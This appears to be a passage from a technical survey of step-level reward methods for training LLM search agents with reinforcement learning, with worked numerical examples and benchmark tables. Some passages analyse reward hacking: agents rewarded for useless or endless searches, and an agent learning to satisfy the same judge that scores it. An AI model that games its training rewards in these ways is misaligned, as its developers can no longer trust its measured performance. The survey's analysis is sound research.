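Suppose that in the example about film F, ℓ is −3.0 at the start, −2.0 after the agent finds the film's article and −0.5 after it finds the director's. These are typical probabilities per token of 5%, 14% and 61%. D's searches leave ℓ unchanged. The group then has seven gains: 1.0 and 1.5 for A, 1.0 for B, 1.0 and 1.5 for C, and two zeros for D. Their mean is 0.857 and their standard deviation is 0.580, so a gain of 1.0 normalizes to +0.246, a gain of 1.5 to +1.108 and a gain of zero to −1.477.

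| Attempt | First search | Second search | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: finds both articles, answers correctly | +2.35 | +2.11 | +1 |
| B: finds the first, guesses correctly | +1.25 | none | +1 |
| C: finds both, misreads the second | +0.35 | +0.11 | −1 |
| D: sends a useless query twice | −3.95 | −2.48 | −1 |

GRPO would have given C's two searches −1 each. IGPO gives them slightly positive values and penalizes the misreading, but it still gives B full credit for deciding to stop and guess. The step reward also distinguishes between steps when every attempt fails. In a group with only C and D, the outcome rewards contribute nothing, but C's searches get +1.92 and +1.35 and D's get −1.92 and −0.96.

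### How much IGPO improved accuracy

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 instruct models to use Google search, with 16 attempts per question and at most ten turns per attempt. They compared IGPO with GRPO under the same settings and scored answers by F1.

| Model and reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, answer only (GRPO) | 27.5 | 29.4 | 12.1 | 35.7 | 32.3 |
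| 3B, gain only | 28.1 | 37.5 | 17.6 | 43.8 | 34.6 |
| 3B, both (IGPO) | 47.8 | 51.4 | 24.8 | 58.4 | 48.9 |
| 7B, answer only (GRPO) | 48.9 | 57.7 | 25.0 | 65.1 | 51.9 |
| 7B, gain only | 52.1 | 63.3 | 28.9 | 69.8 | 53.5 |
| 7B, both (IGPO) | 59.0 | 72.1 | 32.7 | 77.0 | 60.2 |

These are among the largest improvements reported for a step reward, although other groups have since got weaker results from IGPO in their own code. With both model sizes, the gain reward alone outperformed GRPO on all four multi-hop sets but did worse on all three single-hop sets. This pattern is consistent with the reward mainly helping with searches that only become useful later.

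It's harder to explain why the two rewards did so much better together. For the 3B model, replacing the answer reward with the gain added 2.3 points, while using both added 16.6. Wang and colleagues point out that small models produce many groups of attempts that all earn the same answer reward, and GRPO learns nothing from these. The combination may work better because the gain gives the model something to learn from in such groups, while the answer reward gives it credit for answering well, which the gain alone never does.

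The details of the calculation mattered much less. With the 7B model, using plain probabilities and normalizing gains and outcomes together gave an average of 58.7. Normalizing them separately raised this to 59.4, and switching to log probabilities gave the final 60.2. IGPO improved faster than GRPO per token used in training updates, and its lead widened as training went on.

To test whether IGPO's agents reached right answers by bad reasoning, Wang and colleagues took the questions that both the IGPO and GRPO agents had answered perfectly and removed the final answers. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to infer each answer from the remaining reasoning alone. It succeeded on 92.0% of the 7B IGPO agent's attempts and 89.0% of the GRPO agent's, and on 94.6% and 91.2% for the 3B agents. IGPO's reasoning therefore led to the answer slightly more often, but this doesn't establish that the retrieved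 pages supported the answer, because Gemini could have found it in a guess the agent had written down. Such a guess could also raise IGPO's step reward, since the transcript used to compute that reward includes the agent's reasoning.

### Good searches with negative scores

The HotpotQA question "Who is the author of Childhood?" has Leo Tolstoy as its reference answer, but Nathalie Sarraute also wrote a book called *Childhood*. When IGPO's agent searched for the title and settled on Sarraute, the step scored −0.81. An outcome reward would also have marked this attempt wrong, but IGPO penalizes the specific step as well, even though the search was reasonable. Wang and colleagues found many such ambiguous questions in the training data and consider them, rather than the method, the main reason IGPO did worse than GRPO on 3.6% of test questions. However, anyone who trains with IGPO has to use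 data like this.

A search can also lower the probability of the right answer when the question is clear. In another example, the agent had to find the birthday of the mother of Augusta Marie of Holstein-Gottorp. It looked up Augusta Marie, then her parents, then her mother, with gains of −0.39, +0.45 and +0.78, and answered correctly. Looking up the person named in the question is a sensible way to begin, but Wang and colleagues treat the first search as a failed retrieval that deserved its penalty. The probability probably dropped because the page gave Augusta Marie's own date of birth, which competes with her mother's. Adding later rewards largely corrects the problem here, because it gives the first search a total of +0.84.

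IG-Search scores each search by comparing the retrieved documents with random ones. Liang and colleagues found that well-written queries got slightly negative scores when the model already knew the answer, because the documents added little and introduced competing facts. Penalizing negative scores in full could also make the model stop searching, since that would avoid the penalties. They therefore ignore scores between −0.5 and 0.5 and count the remaining negative ones at a tenth of their value. With these changes, a 3B model averaged 43.0% exact match over seven question sets, 1.6 points more than the best method they tested that scored only whole attempts.

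### Why subtracting a mean can reward useless searches

Before normalization, the gains from m searches telescope to ℓₘ − ℓ₀, as in potential-based shaping. Normalization breaks this. If μ is the group's mean gain and σ its standard deviation, the normalized gains add up to

(ℓₘ − ℓ₀ − mμ) / σ

so the total now depends on the number of searches. GRPO avoids this problem with outcome rewards because each attempt has exactly one, and subtracting the mean lowers them all by the same amount. With step rewards, an attempt that makes five searches has the mean subtracted five times.

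When the mean gain is positive, as in the example about film F, every additional search carries a penalty. A useless search gets −1.48. Even a search with a gain of 0.5 would get about −0.6, because it helped less than average.

When the mean gain is negative, a useless search gets a positive score. Suppose one attempt at a hard question makes two misleading searches, with gains of −1.0 and −0.6, and another makes two useless searches, each with a gain of 0. The mean is −0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.42, so each useless search scores +0.94, for a total of +1.89. If the second attempt makes ten more useless searches, the mean moves closer to zero and each one scores only +0.39, but the total for all twelve rises to +4.73. Training on this group would encourage the agent to keep making useless searches. Nobody has reported how often the mean is negative. A negative mean seems most likely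 on hard questions, where many searches turn up plausible wrong answers.

Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A²TGPO*, raise two related objections. Early and late searches take place in very different situations, so comparing them all with a single mean is unfair. The sums also tend to be larger for steps with more searches after them. Their method compares each search only with searches at the same position in other attempts, then divides each sum by the square root of the number of gains in it. They report that it beats earlier reinforcement learning methods by an average of 1.75 points on multi-hop questions and 1.69 on single-hop ones.

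This limits the reward for making extra searches. If only one attempt makes a tenth search, that search has nothing to be compared with and scores zero. But a useless third search still earns a positive score if the other attempts' third searches did harm. In the example about film F, the method also stops rewarding C's searches, giving them −0.09 and −0.29. A and C did equally well at each position, and the normalized gains are too small to outweigh the −1 for C's wrong answer.

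### Rewards that leave out the mean

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, don't normalize the step rewards at all. They also measure the gain with a frozen copy of the model from before training, so that the same transcript always gets the same score. A step's reward is based on the share of the remaining gap that it closes:

δ = log( gap before the step / gap after the step )

The gap is −ℓ plus a small constant, 0.1. With the values from the film example, it shrinks from 3.1 to 2.1 to 0.6, so the two good searches receive rewards of 0.39 and 1.25. A search that changes nothing receives zero. The rewards still telescope, because each intermediate gap appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator and cancels.

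A search often returns only a list of links, and the agent finds the evidence when it opens one. TRACE therefore averages each step's reward with those of the next two steps, giving later ones less weight. For the last few steps, it also adds a multiple of the attempt's GRPO advantage. It then multiplies each step's result by 0.2 and adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage. The rewards telescope exactly only before this averaging.

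With these weights, TRACE has a much weaker effect than IGPO on short attempts. C's searches get −1.10 and −1.07, and D's get −1.26 and −1.32, so training still discourages C's good searches almost as much as D's. If every attempt fails, C's searches get +0.15 and +0.25, and D's get zero.

Tao and colleagues designed TRACE for longer attempts. They trained agents on synthetic questions that require several documents, and allowed up to 60 tool calls. They tested the agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed document collection, and on three other question sets that use the open web. The controls used the same models, data and search tools.

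| Model and method | BrowseComp-Plus | BrowseComp | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GRPO | 30.0 | 5.1 | 38.8 | 44.0 | 29.5 |
| 4B, TRACE | 35.6 | 6.7 | 44.6 | 49.0 | 34.0 |
| 30B, GRPO | 36.4 | 10.8 | 45.6 | 37.0 | 32.5 |
| 30B, TRACE | 42.6 | 12.9 | 52.0 | 45.0 | 38.1 |

TRACE won all eight comparisons, so the overall result is unlikely to be due to chance. The tests of its parts are less certain because each used one training run. On BrowseComp-Plus, adding the plain change in log probability to GRPO raised the 4B model's score from 30.0 to 32.4, and the version based on the remaining gap reached 35.5. Crediting each step with progress too far ahead lowered the score to 28.9, below GRPO alone. Giving the step rewards too much weight also lowered the score by several points.

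The rewards for single steps show what the method can detect. In one example, the agent had to find who managed a suicide-prevention program for the rail industry. Its four tool calls received +1.63, −1.03, −1.04 and +6.05, and its final answer received +0.03. The fourth call opened the page that named the manager. In a failed attempt, the agent had to count how many of three women shared a particular surname. It searched a page for "Bush", found no match and wrongly concluded that none of them had that name. The call received −4.05, although the search was reasonable and the mistake was in what the agent concluded from it. The reference answer was also only "2", and the probability of a single digit can change for reasons that have little to do with evidence.

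### Preventing a collapse

In Dou's (2026) *CIGPO*, the step reward mattered because it kept training going. The agent, a 3B model, answered HotpotQA questions by choosing documents to read from a prepared list. An answer in the wrong format earned −2. With GRPO, the model reached an F1 of 0.430 after 50 training steps, then began to produce badly formatted text more and more often. By step 150 every output was invalid. All the attempts in each group earned −2, so every advantage was zero and the model could not recover.

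CIGPO adds the gain for each document. A frozen model measures this gain using the question and the documents but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't raise its score by writing down a guess. Dou normalizes gains and outcomes separately and doesn't add later rewards to earlier steps. F1 reached 0.518 after 200 steps, and only 12.3% of outputs were invalid.

At step 50, however, CIGPO scored 0.429, almost the same as GRPO. CIGPO's advantage came from avoiding the collapse, and Dou suggests that any step reward with enough variation might also have prevented it. The experiment used groups of only two attempts, which makes ties very common. Exact match fell from 0.242 at step 100 to 0.150 at step 200 while F1 rose, so the agent increasingly gave answers that overlapped with the reference without matching it. Dou ran each method once, on one dataset.

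### Asking for an answer instead of a probability

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *OASES* to measuring how probable the model finds the reference answer. They argue that telling the model it has enough information imposes a decision to stop that the agent didn't make. They add that training the model to give better probability scores would be risky, because it could learn to assign the reference answer a high probability with or without evidence.

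OASES instead has the agent write a short answer after every search and scores it by F1. The step reward is half the change in this score. OASES also trains the agent on these short answers to make it better at judging what it has found. The short answers make up 15% of the text generated in training.

Zhang and colleagues give an example to show the reward working, but it also shows that the reward is noisy. The agent had to find the birthday of the director of *The Opposite of Sex*, which is April 14, 1955. Before searching, it answered "April 20, 1962" and scored 0.33 for getting the month right. After a search that only identified the director, it answered "April 14, 1950" and scored 0.67. The search was useful, but it earned its reward because the model happened to produce the right day. For a question with a one-word answer, such as the director's country of birth, a first search will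 often earn nothing.

With a 7B model, OASES averaged an F1 of 50.0 over five question sets, compared with 45.9 for the best earlier method. Zhang and colleagues also reran TIPS, which rewards steps for making the right answer more likely according to a teacher model, and it averaged 38.8. But their agent without step rewards or training on short answers already beat the earlier methods on the three sets where they tested it.

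| Training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 58.4 | 58.0 | 28.8 |
| Short answers only | 58.8 | 58.6 | 27.6 |
| Step rewards only, scored with the agent's own answers | 57.2 | 57.8 | 27.5 |
| Step rewards only, scored with GPT-4o's answers | 57.4 | 58.8 | 28.2 |
| Both (OASES) | 60.6 | 59.7 | 30.7 |

The full method added about two points. Without the training on short answers, step rewards lowered the scores on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, even when a stronger model wrote the answers. One reason may be that an agent trained only to search can become bad at answering partway through. Midway through one attempt that ended correctly, such an agent answered "2,161,000" to a question about the use of a room, copying a number from an example in its prompt. All these differences are small, though. The full method scores 59.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA in this comparison and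 58.1 in the paper's main results, a gap almost as large as the gain from the full method.

### Why these rewards need a known answer

All of these rewards require a reference answer, because each one measures either the probability of that answer or the overlap with it. Newer uses of the gain also require one. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the gain to decide which unfinished attempts to extend. *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) uses it to identify which steps get too much weight when an agent learns from a teacher model.

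The reference answer also has to be short. Tao and colleagues doubt that the method would work for long or open-ended outputs. There are many good ways to write a research report, and the probability of any one version depends heavily on its wording. A trainer also cannot replace the missing reference with the agent's own conclusion, because this would reward any step that made the agent more confident, whether or not the conclusion was right.

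## Experiments that infer a step's value from the outcomes of many attempts

A trainer can estimate a step's value by letting the agent continue from that step many times and counting how often it succeeds. Unlike measuring how probable the reference answer has become after the step, this also works on tasks that have a pass-or-fail test but no reference answer, such as buying the right item in an online shop. But a reliable count takes many attempts, so most of these methods are designed to work with fewer.

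### Continuing many times from one step

The basic version, called a Monte Carlo estimate, runs *k* continuations from a step and uses the share that succeed as the step's value. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) lists VinePPO (2024) as an example.

If the true success rate is *p*, an estimate from *k* continuations has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*). At a success rate of one half, the standard deviation is 0.25 with four continuations and 0.0625 with 64, so using 16 times as many continuations cuts the typical error to a quarter.

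Four continuations of each choice can be enough when their success rates differ greatly. If looking up the film's director leads to the right country 80% of the time and guessing does so 20% of the time, looking it up will have the higher success rate in 94% of such comparisons. But if the true rates are 60% and 50%, even 64 continuations of each leave a typical error of about 9 percentage points in the estimated difference, almost as large as the true difference of 10 points.

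The computation required also grows quickly with the length of the task. In an attempt with four equally long steps, running four continuations after every step except the last takes as much computation as six more full attempts, and running 64 after each takes as much as 96 full attempts. With 40 steps, these figures rise to 78 and 1,248.

The four example attempts already give a rough version of this estimate if A, B and C share their first search and A and C also share their second.

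| Point in the attempt | Choice | Attempts | Success rate | Difference from the average at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Find the film's article | A, B, C | 2/3 | +0.17 |
| Start | Send a useless query | D | 0 | −0.50 |
| After the film's article | Look up the director | A, C | 1/2 | −0.17 |
| After the film's article | Guess | B | 1 | +0.33 |
| After the director's article | Read it correctly | A | 1 | +0.50 |
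| After the director's article | Misread it | C | 0 | −0.50 |

A and C differ only in how they read the last article, so comparing them penalizes C's misreading and not its searches. However, looking up the director scores worse than guessing, because the only attempt that guessed happened to be right. More attempts would correct this if guessing succeeds less often than looking the director up.

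### ReasonRAG: comparing steps in a search tree

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, used step values to build a fixed training set for an agent called ReasonRAG. They had GPT-4o answer questions by tree search. The program repeatedly picks a promising or little-explored step, has GPT-4o write a next step, scores it, and updates the values of the steps that led to it. A step's value is defined as

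value = average over *k* continuations of (F1 of the answer × α^number of steps)

where α is at most 1 and makes long attempts worth less. This discount is meant to discourage unnecessary searches, but it also favors guessing. ReasonRAG counts each query, each extraction of evidence and the answer as a step, so A takes five steps and B takes three. With α = 0.9, guessing would have a higher value than looking up the director if guesses were right more than 65% of the time, even though looking it up works 80% of the time.

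The team started with 9,000 questions and obtained 13,289 pairs of alternative next steps from 4,603 of them. They then trained a 7B model with direct preference optimization, which makes the model more likely to write the higher-valued step in each pair and less likely to write the other. The model does not attempt any questions during this training.

Many of the values came from a language model judge, which had the right answer and scored partial attempts because running each one to the end was too slow. These scores can be very different from the values that real continuations would give. One question was which of two films had the director who died later. The judge gave 15 points out of 100 to a partial attempt that had looked up only the first film's director, partly because it had ignored the second film. It gave 88 to a complete attempt that began with the same query and ended with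 the right answer. Continuing from that query would have shown whether it was a good start, but the judge marked the partial attempt down for being unfinished.

The table shows average exact match over five question sets.

| Training of the 7B model | Questions | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None, same workflow | 0 | 22.0% |
| Imitating the preferred steps | about 5,000 | 23.9% |
| Outcome reward | about 5,000 | 21.3% |
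| Outcome reward | about 10,000 | 32.0% |
| ReasonRAG | about 5,000 | 34.4% |
| Search-R1 | about 90,000 | 32.8% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that ReasonRAG beat Search-R1 with far fewer questions. But their own outcome-trained agent came within a point of Search-R1 with only 10,000 questions, so Search-R1 probably didn't need most of its 90,000. It is fairer to compare ReasonRAG's 5,000 questions with the outcome-trained agent's 10,000. Even that comparison leaves out the computation needed to grow a tree for each question with GPT-4o, a much stronger model, and the team acknowledges that collecting step-level data takes longer. Training the model only to imitate the preferred steps from GPT-4o barely helped, so it also needed to learn which steps were worse.

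### Tree-GRPO: attempts that share a beginning

Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added branching to GRPO itself, using the agent's own attempts. Their method, Tree-GRPO, first makes M complete attempts at a question, each of which becomes the trunk of a tree. It then picks N random steps in each tree and continues from each one to a new answer. A branch starts halfway along on average, so it requires about half as much generation as a full attempt. The usual setting, M = 2 and N = 2, produces six attempts with about as much generation as four full ones.

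Each attempt's advantage is the sum of two parts. One compares its outcome with those of the other attempts in its tree, and the other compares it with those of all attempts across every tree. Suppose A and C are the two branches of one tree. Their advantages are +1 and −1 within the tree and also +1 and −1 across all four attempts, for totals of +2 and −2. The updates to their shared searches roughly cancel, while training reinforces A's reading and discourages C's. Ordinary GRPO would do the same if A and C wrote identical queries, but branching guarantees that they do. The shared searches would get credit only if attempts in this tree succeeded more often than those in other trees.

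The table gives average exact match on the four multi-hop question sets, with the same budget for both methods.

| Model | GRPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.3% | 19.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.4% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 41.8% | 45.3% |

With the Qwen 3B model, Tree-GRPO on a budget equivalent to four attempts per question also beat GRPO on a budget of 16, which scored 33.9%. Part of the improvement came from having more attempts. Using the branches but comparing all attempts in one group raised the score from 31.8% to 33.8%, and adding the comparison within each tree raised it to 36.8%. At twice the budget, these two gains were again 2 and 3 points. At the smaller budget, training collapsed when attempts were compared only within trees, because the average of three attempts per tree was too unreliable.

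Where the branches start also matters. When Ji and colleagues let them start in the middle of a step, the 3B model scored only 22.2%, well below ordinary GRPO. They also trained agents on live web search. A 14B model trained with their method reached an F1 of 21.0 on GAIA, compared with 16.4 with GRPO, but on the harder BrowseComp it reached only 2.6, compared with 2.4. They attribute the small gain on BrowseComp to a lack of suitable training questions.

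Zong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found Tree-GRPO unstable in their own runs. In *AT²PO*, they branch from the steps where the model was least certain of its words instead of from random steps. They make 22 attempts per question with about the computation of 16, average the outcomes back up the tree, and use each step's average as its advantage. With a 4B model, the full method averaged 48.8% on multi-hop questions, compared with 46.0% for GRPO. The step values added only 0.5 points, while a change to how GRPO limits its updates, which treats each step as a unit, added 2.3.

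Subtracting the previous step's value, which should isolate each step's contribution, lowered the score from 48.8% to 45.8%. One likely reason is that most steps in such a tree have only one continuation. A step with one continuation by definition has the same value as the next step, so the difference is zero and the next step gets no training signal.

### GiGPO: finding situations that repeat

A method can avoid branching if independent attempts pass through the same situation anyway. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on simulated household tasks and online shopping, where agents often return to the same room or page. Its method, GiGPO, makes eight ordinary attempts and then groups the steps taken from identical states. Each step's score is the reward that followed it, discounted for delay. GiGPO compares this score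 with the others in the group and adds the result to the attempt's ordinary GRPO advantage.

In one example, an agent on a page of search results opens the wrong product, goes back, and opens the right one. In another attempt, the agent goes from the same results to the next page and fails. GiGPO ranks opening the right product first, opening the wrong one second because success came later, and going to the next page last.

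The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Model and task | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, household tasks | 72.8% | 86.7% |
| 7B, household tasks | 77.6% | 90.8% |
| 1.5B, online shop | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| 7B, online shop | 66.1% | 72.8% |

The gains on household tasks are much larger than the variation between runs. Grouping and scoring the steps added only about half a second to a six-minute training iteration. The method worked because states repeated often. In the household tasks, more than 65% of the groups contained at least two steps.

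A search agent's state is harder to match because it is the whole transcript. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that noise or small differences can hide matching states, and that GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO when no states match. They suggest grouping similar states instead, but this could group states that differ in important ways. For example, two agents may both be reading the article about the director when only one has checked that this person directed the film. Grouping them would credit or blame their next steps for a difference that arose earlier.

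### Estimating which facts lead to success

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) avoids matching whole states by matching the facts that agents find. Its agent, FactAgent, writes short structured facts from its search results into a store. At each step it sees only the question, the store and the latest results. After a group of attempts, a program clusters facts that mean the same thing, using text similarity and then rules that keep apart facts with different numbers or a negation. If N attempts stored a fact from the cluster and S of them succeeded, the cluster's estimated success rate is

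(S + 0.5) / (N + 1)

The added constants keep a fact that appeared in one successful attempt from scoring 100%. The fact's utility is this estimate minus the group's overall success rate.

In the running example, A, B and C all store the director's name, and two of them succeed. The estimate for the name is 2.5/4 = 0.625, and its utility is +0.125. If A stores the right country and C stores a wrong one, the utilities of those facts are +0.25 and −0.25, so C's misreading is penalized at the step where it happened. If C instead stores the right country and makes its mistake only in the answer, the country appears in one success and one failure. Its utility is then zero, so finding it earns no reward.

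The step reward is the change in the total utility of the stored facts, where the total is first passed through a function that limits extreme values. The step that stores a fact gets 80% of the reward, and the search that found it gets 20%. Storing the same fact again earns nothing. The paper describes this as potential-based shaping, but the agent keeps the reward for its final total, so the usual guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged doesn't apply.

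FactAgent averaged 45.4% exact match over seven question sets with a 3B model and 51.2% with a 7B model, compared with 44.3% and 48.0% for the best earlier agents. It needs no extra attempts, though it uses more memory in training. Without the step rewards, the 7B version scored 40.5%, less than the 43.2% the paper lists for Search-R1. This suggests some of the 10.7-point gain from step rewards came from fixing a problem that the fact store had created. With only an outcome reward, the agent didn't learn to store more of the relevant facts as training went on, and in this design the agent can no longer see an unstored fact after its next search.

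These utilities also measure association rather than causation. If every agent that opens the director's article stores both the birthplace and the birth date, the two facts get the same utility, even though only the birthplace helps answer the question.

### Predicting success with a trained model

A trainer can also generate many attempts once and use them to train a model to predict success. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *PiCA*, trained a 3B model on about 60,000 attempts at MuSiQue questions. From a partial attempt, it estimates the probability that the final answer will be right. The step reward is the change in the logarithm of this probability. The training data also marked steps that found a needed sub-question or its answer, and training pushed the model to treat these as progress, so the model learned from more than outcomes.

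Averaged over three runs, exact match on seven question sets was 39.6% with a 3B agent and 42.6% with a 7B agent, each about five points higher than PPO with only an outcome reward. Liu and colleagues subtract a penalty from the third step onward, which can grow with each further step, to keep agents from collecting step rewards by searching endlessly. With the penalty but no step reward, the agent wrote less and less to avoid the penalty, and its performance collapsed after about 100 training steps.

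### When the outcome itself is misleading

Step values estimated from final answers can reward lucky guesses, as outcome rewards do. *ProRAG* (2026), which trains a process reward model with tree search, notes that rewarding right answers can also reinforce redundant searches.

Suppose guessing from the film's article leads to the right answer 90% of the time and looking up the director does so 80% of the time. Running more continuations would reduce the random error in these estimates, but it would also make guessing more certain to score higher. If the model already remembers the answer, nearly every continuation succeeds, so a useful search and a useless one get almost the same value.

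Evidence other than the outcome can help, such as PiCA's labels for useful steps. FactAgent also gives no outcome reward when its fact store is empty, which stops it from answering purely from memory. But B would pass that check, because it had stored the director's name before guessing the country.

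## Experiments in which a judge model scores each step

*PRO-Step* (2026) trains a judge model to check whether each step's logic is valid and whether the evidence supports it. The paper argues that step scores based on the final answer also give credit to bad searches that happen to end in the right answer. A tree search guided by the judge finds pairs of sound and flawed steps, and the agent learns to prefer the sound ones. The trained agent had the best average exact match and F1 over five question sets among the methods compared.

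Most other teams combine a judge's scores with an outcome reward, and their results depend on both how they combine them and how good the judge is.

### PPR: points for each round of searching

*Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced principle process reward (PPR). After each search, a judge model with 8 billion parameters receives the question, the earlier rounds, and the latest reasoning, query and results, but not the reference answer. Its instructions list three main principles: whether the agent took the right information from the results, whether it wrote a good query, and whether it was right to search. The judge picks the principles that apply, writes a short analysis and gives points out of a maximum. The step score is the ratio, so 4 points out of 6 becomes 0.67. A round with missing markers scores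 zero.

The reward for the round is then

step reward = step score + outcome reward − 1

where the outcome reward is exact match. A round in a successful attempt therefore earns between 0 and 1, and a round in a failed attempt earns between −1 and 0. The answer earns the outcome reward separately.

This rule keeps an agent from being rewarded for impressive searches that lead to wrong answers, but the objection in PRO-Step applies to it. In one example, an agent had to say whether King Diamond or Bob Marley is from Europe. It searched for the word "query", got pages about a Quaker practice, and answered correctly from memory. The judge gave the round 1 point out of 6, but the round still received +0.17 because the answer was right. The judge also accepted the agent's claim that King Diamond was born in Germany, although he is Danish.

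The table shows a 3B model's average exact match on three single-hop question sets under different ways of using the scores.

| Reward | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Outcome only (Search-R1) | 42.9% |
| Outcome plus unadjusted step scores | 38.4% |
| Outcome plus step scores scaled to the size of the outcome reward | 43.6% |
| Step scores summed and added to the outcome reward | 44.6% |
| PPR, judge given no principles | 35.5% |
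| PPR | 49.1% |

With unadjusted scores, the agent did worse than with no judge. The choice of judge also mattered. When Xu and colleagues used three other models as judges for a 7B agent, the agent averaged between 32.6% and 34.9% over seven question sets, compared with 37.6% for Search-R1. The general-purpose models often failed to return a score in the required format, and the best of the three had not been trained for this task.

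With its own judge, PPR averaged 37.5% with a 3B instruct model and 40.0% with a 7B instruct model, compared with 32.7% and 37.6% for Search-R1. But Xu and colleagues ran Search-R1 themselves and got weaker results than its developers did. Starting from the 7B base model, PPR averaged about 39%, while the published figure for Search-R1 is 43.1%. With the 3B base model, PPR reached 35.7%, while Jin, Yoon and colleagues reached 38.9% by adding only a format reward. Since PPR's judge also enforces the format, some of PPR's gain may come from that rather than from judging searches.

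### SmartSearch: new and useful queries

PPR's judge once gave full marks to a second search that returned a page the agent had just read. A program can catch this kind of waste more reliably than a judge. *SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026) uses a program to fail any query if too many of the documents it returns have already appeared. A 3B judge then reads the question, the reference answer and the search so far, and decides whether the agent needed the information it searched for and whether the results contain it. A query scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

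In one SmartSearch example, an agent had to find which star of *An Annapolis Story* was born on February 15, 1914. It searched for "birthdate of Kevin McCarthy", got results about the politician of that name, and wrongly ruled out the actor. The judge model gave the query a failing score and an explanation. SmartSearch passes such explanations to a model that rewrites the query, here by adding the word "actor", and the agent continues from the new results. Training can then compare the two attempts, which are identical up to that query.

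In reinforcement learning, an attempt with a right answer receives a reward of 1 minus a small penalty for each bad query, while an attempt with a wrong answer receives a small bonus for each good query. Limits on the penalties and bonuses keep the judge's influence small. The total reward also includes a format reward.

Wen and colleagues also used the judge in two earlier training stages. First, the judge removed any attempt by a 14B agent that contained a bad query, and a 3B model learned to imitate the rest. Then the 3B model trained on pairs of better and worse attempts. The table gives average exact match on four multi-hop question sets after each stage.

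| Stage | With the judge's scores | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 31.7% | 28.7% |
| Preference pairs | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.5% | 35.1% |

The judge helped most in the first stage, where filtering left only 60% of the original data. In the last stage, ordinary GRPO reached 34.8%, and adding only the judge's step reward, without rewriting queries, raised this to 35.8%. WebGPT's reward model was also more useful for selecting answers than for reinforcement learning.

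SmartSearch's lead over other methods is much larger, with a score of 37.5% compared with 30.1% for StepSearch and 29.4% for PPR. However, the model had already passed both by imitating the 14B agent's filtered attempts, so these comparisons provide little evidence about the reward.

### HiPRAG: needless and missing searches

A reward for good queries can't penalize an agent for failing to search when it needed to. *HiPRAG* (2025) addresses this by having a judge check for both unnecessary searches and failures to search when necessary. The agent receives a bonus proportional to the share of its steps with neither mistake, in addition to rewards for the answer and its format.

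If the judge counts attempt B's guess as a missing search, only one of B's two steps is good, so B gets half the bonus even though its answer is right. But the judge has to be able to tell which facts the agent can supply without searching. If the agent can reliably give the director's birthplace from memory, a second search would be unnecessary.

### VERITAS: reasoning that uses the evidence

Zhichao Xu, Zongyu Wu and colleagues, who measured the faithfulness of existing agents in *Beyond Correctness*, used two of their measures to train a new one. Their method, VERITAS, gives each attempt

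reward = exact match + 0.05 × information-think faithfulness + 0.02 × think-answer faithfulness

A 14B judge model scores how the agent's reasoning uses its search results, and a program checks whether the final answer appears in the last piece of reasoning. The team left out think-search faithfulness because agents trained with outcome rewards already did well on it.

They trained a 7B model with Search-R1's code, data and algorithm. The table shows averages over seven question sets.

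| Measure | Outcome only | Plus information-think reward | Plus both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 43.1% | 44.7% | 44.5% |
| Information-think | 0.608 | 0.697 | 0.693 |
| Think-answer | 0.808 | 0.869 | 0.870 |

With both rewards, information-think faithfulness rose by 8.5 percentage points (a relative gain of 14%) and think-answer faithfulness by 6.2 points (7.7%). Think-answer faithfulness rose just as much when it had no reward of its own. Information-think faithfulness rose from 0.762 to 0.929 on Natural Questions but only from 0.349 to 0.356 on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it was lowest.

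The same 14B judge supplied the training reward and measured the result, so the agent may partly have learned to produce what this judge scores highly. VERITAS used a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for its study of existing agents, but not for these results. The gain in exact match, which doesn't depend on a judge, is small, but three training runs with the information-think reward scored 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5%, all above the single outcome-only run.

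The timing of the reward also mattered. VERITAS rewards only exact match during the first pass through the training data, then phases in the faithfulness rewards. When the information-think reward applied from the start, faithfulness reached 0.766 but exact match was only 43.3%. The team calls this reward hacking. That may be right, but the outcome-only agent's exact match was no higher, so this agent may really have become more faithful without losing accuracy. The faithfulness scores can't show which explanation is correct, because they come from the same judge that supplied the training reward.

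### ARBOR: criteria that carry over to other questions

Judges can also compare attempts that all have the same outcome. *ARBOR* does this using a small store of written criteria. When some attempts at a question succeed and others fail, a language model, Qwen3-Plus, compares the best attempt with the worst and with the runner-up, then writes one to three criteria describing what the better attempt did differently. *ARBOR* keeps a draft criterion only if it gives the attempts different scores and those scores don't conflict with their F1 scores. After eight drafts have accumulated, the model merges them into one or two general criteria that don't mention any particular question.

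The store holds at most six criteria, and ARBOR drops any that stop distinguishing between attempts or start to favor the wrong ones. The most used criterion, applied to 101 groups, favors agents that identify a person or thing by its standard name before looking up facts about it. The second most used favors stopping when the evidence is sufficient and not before.

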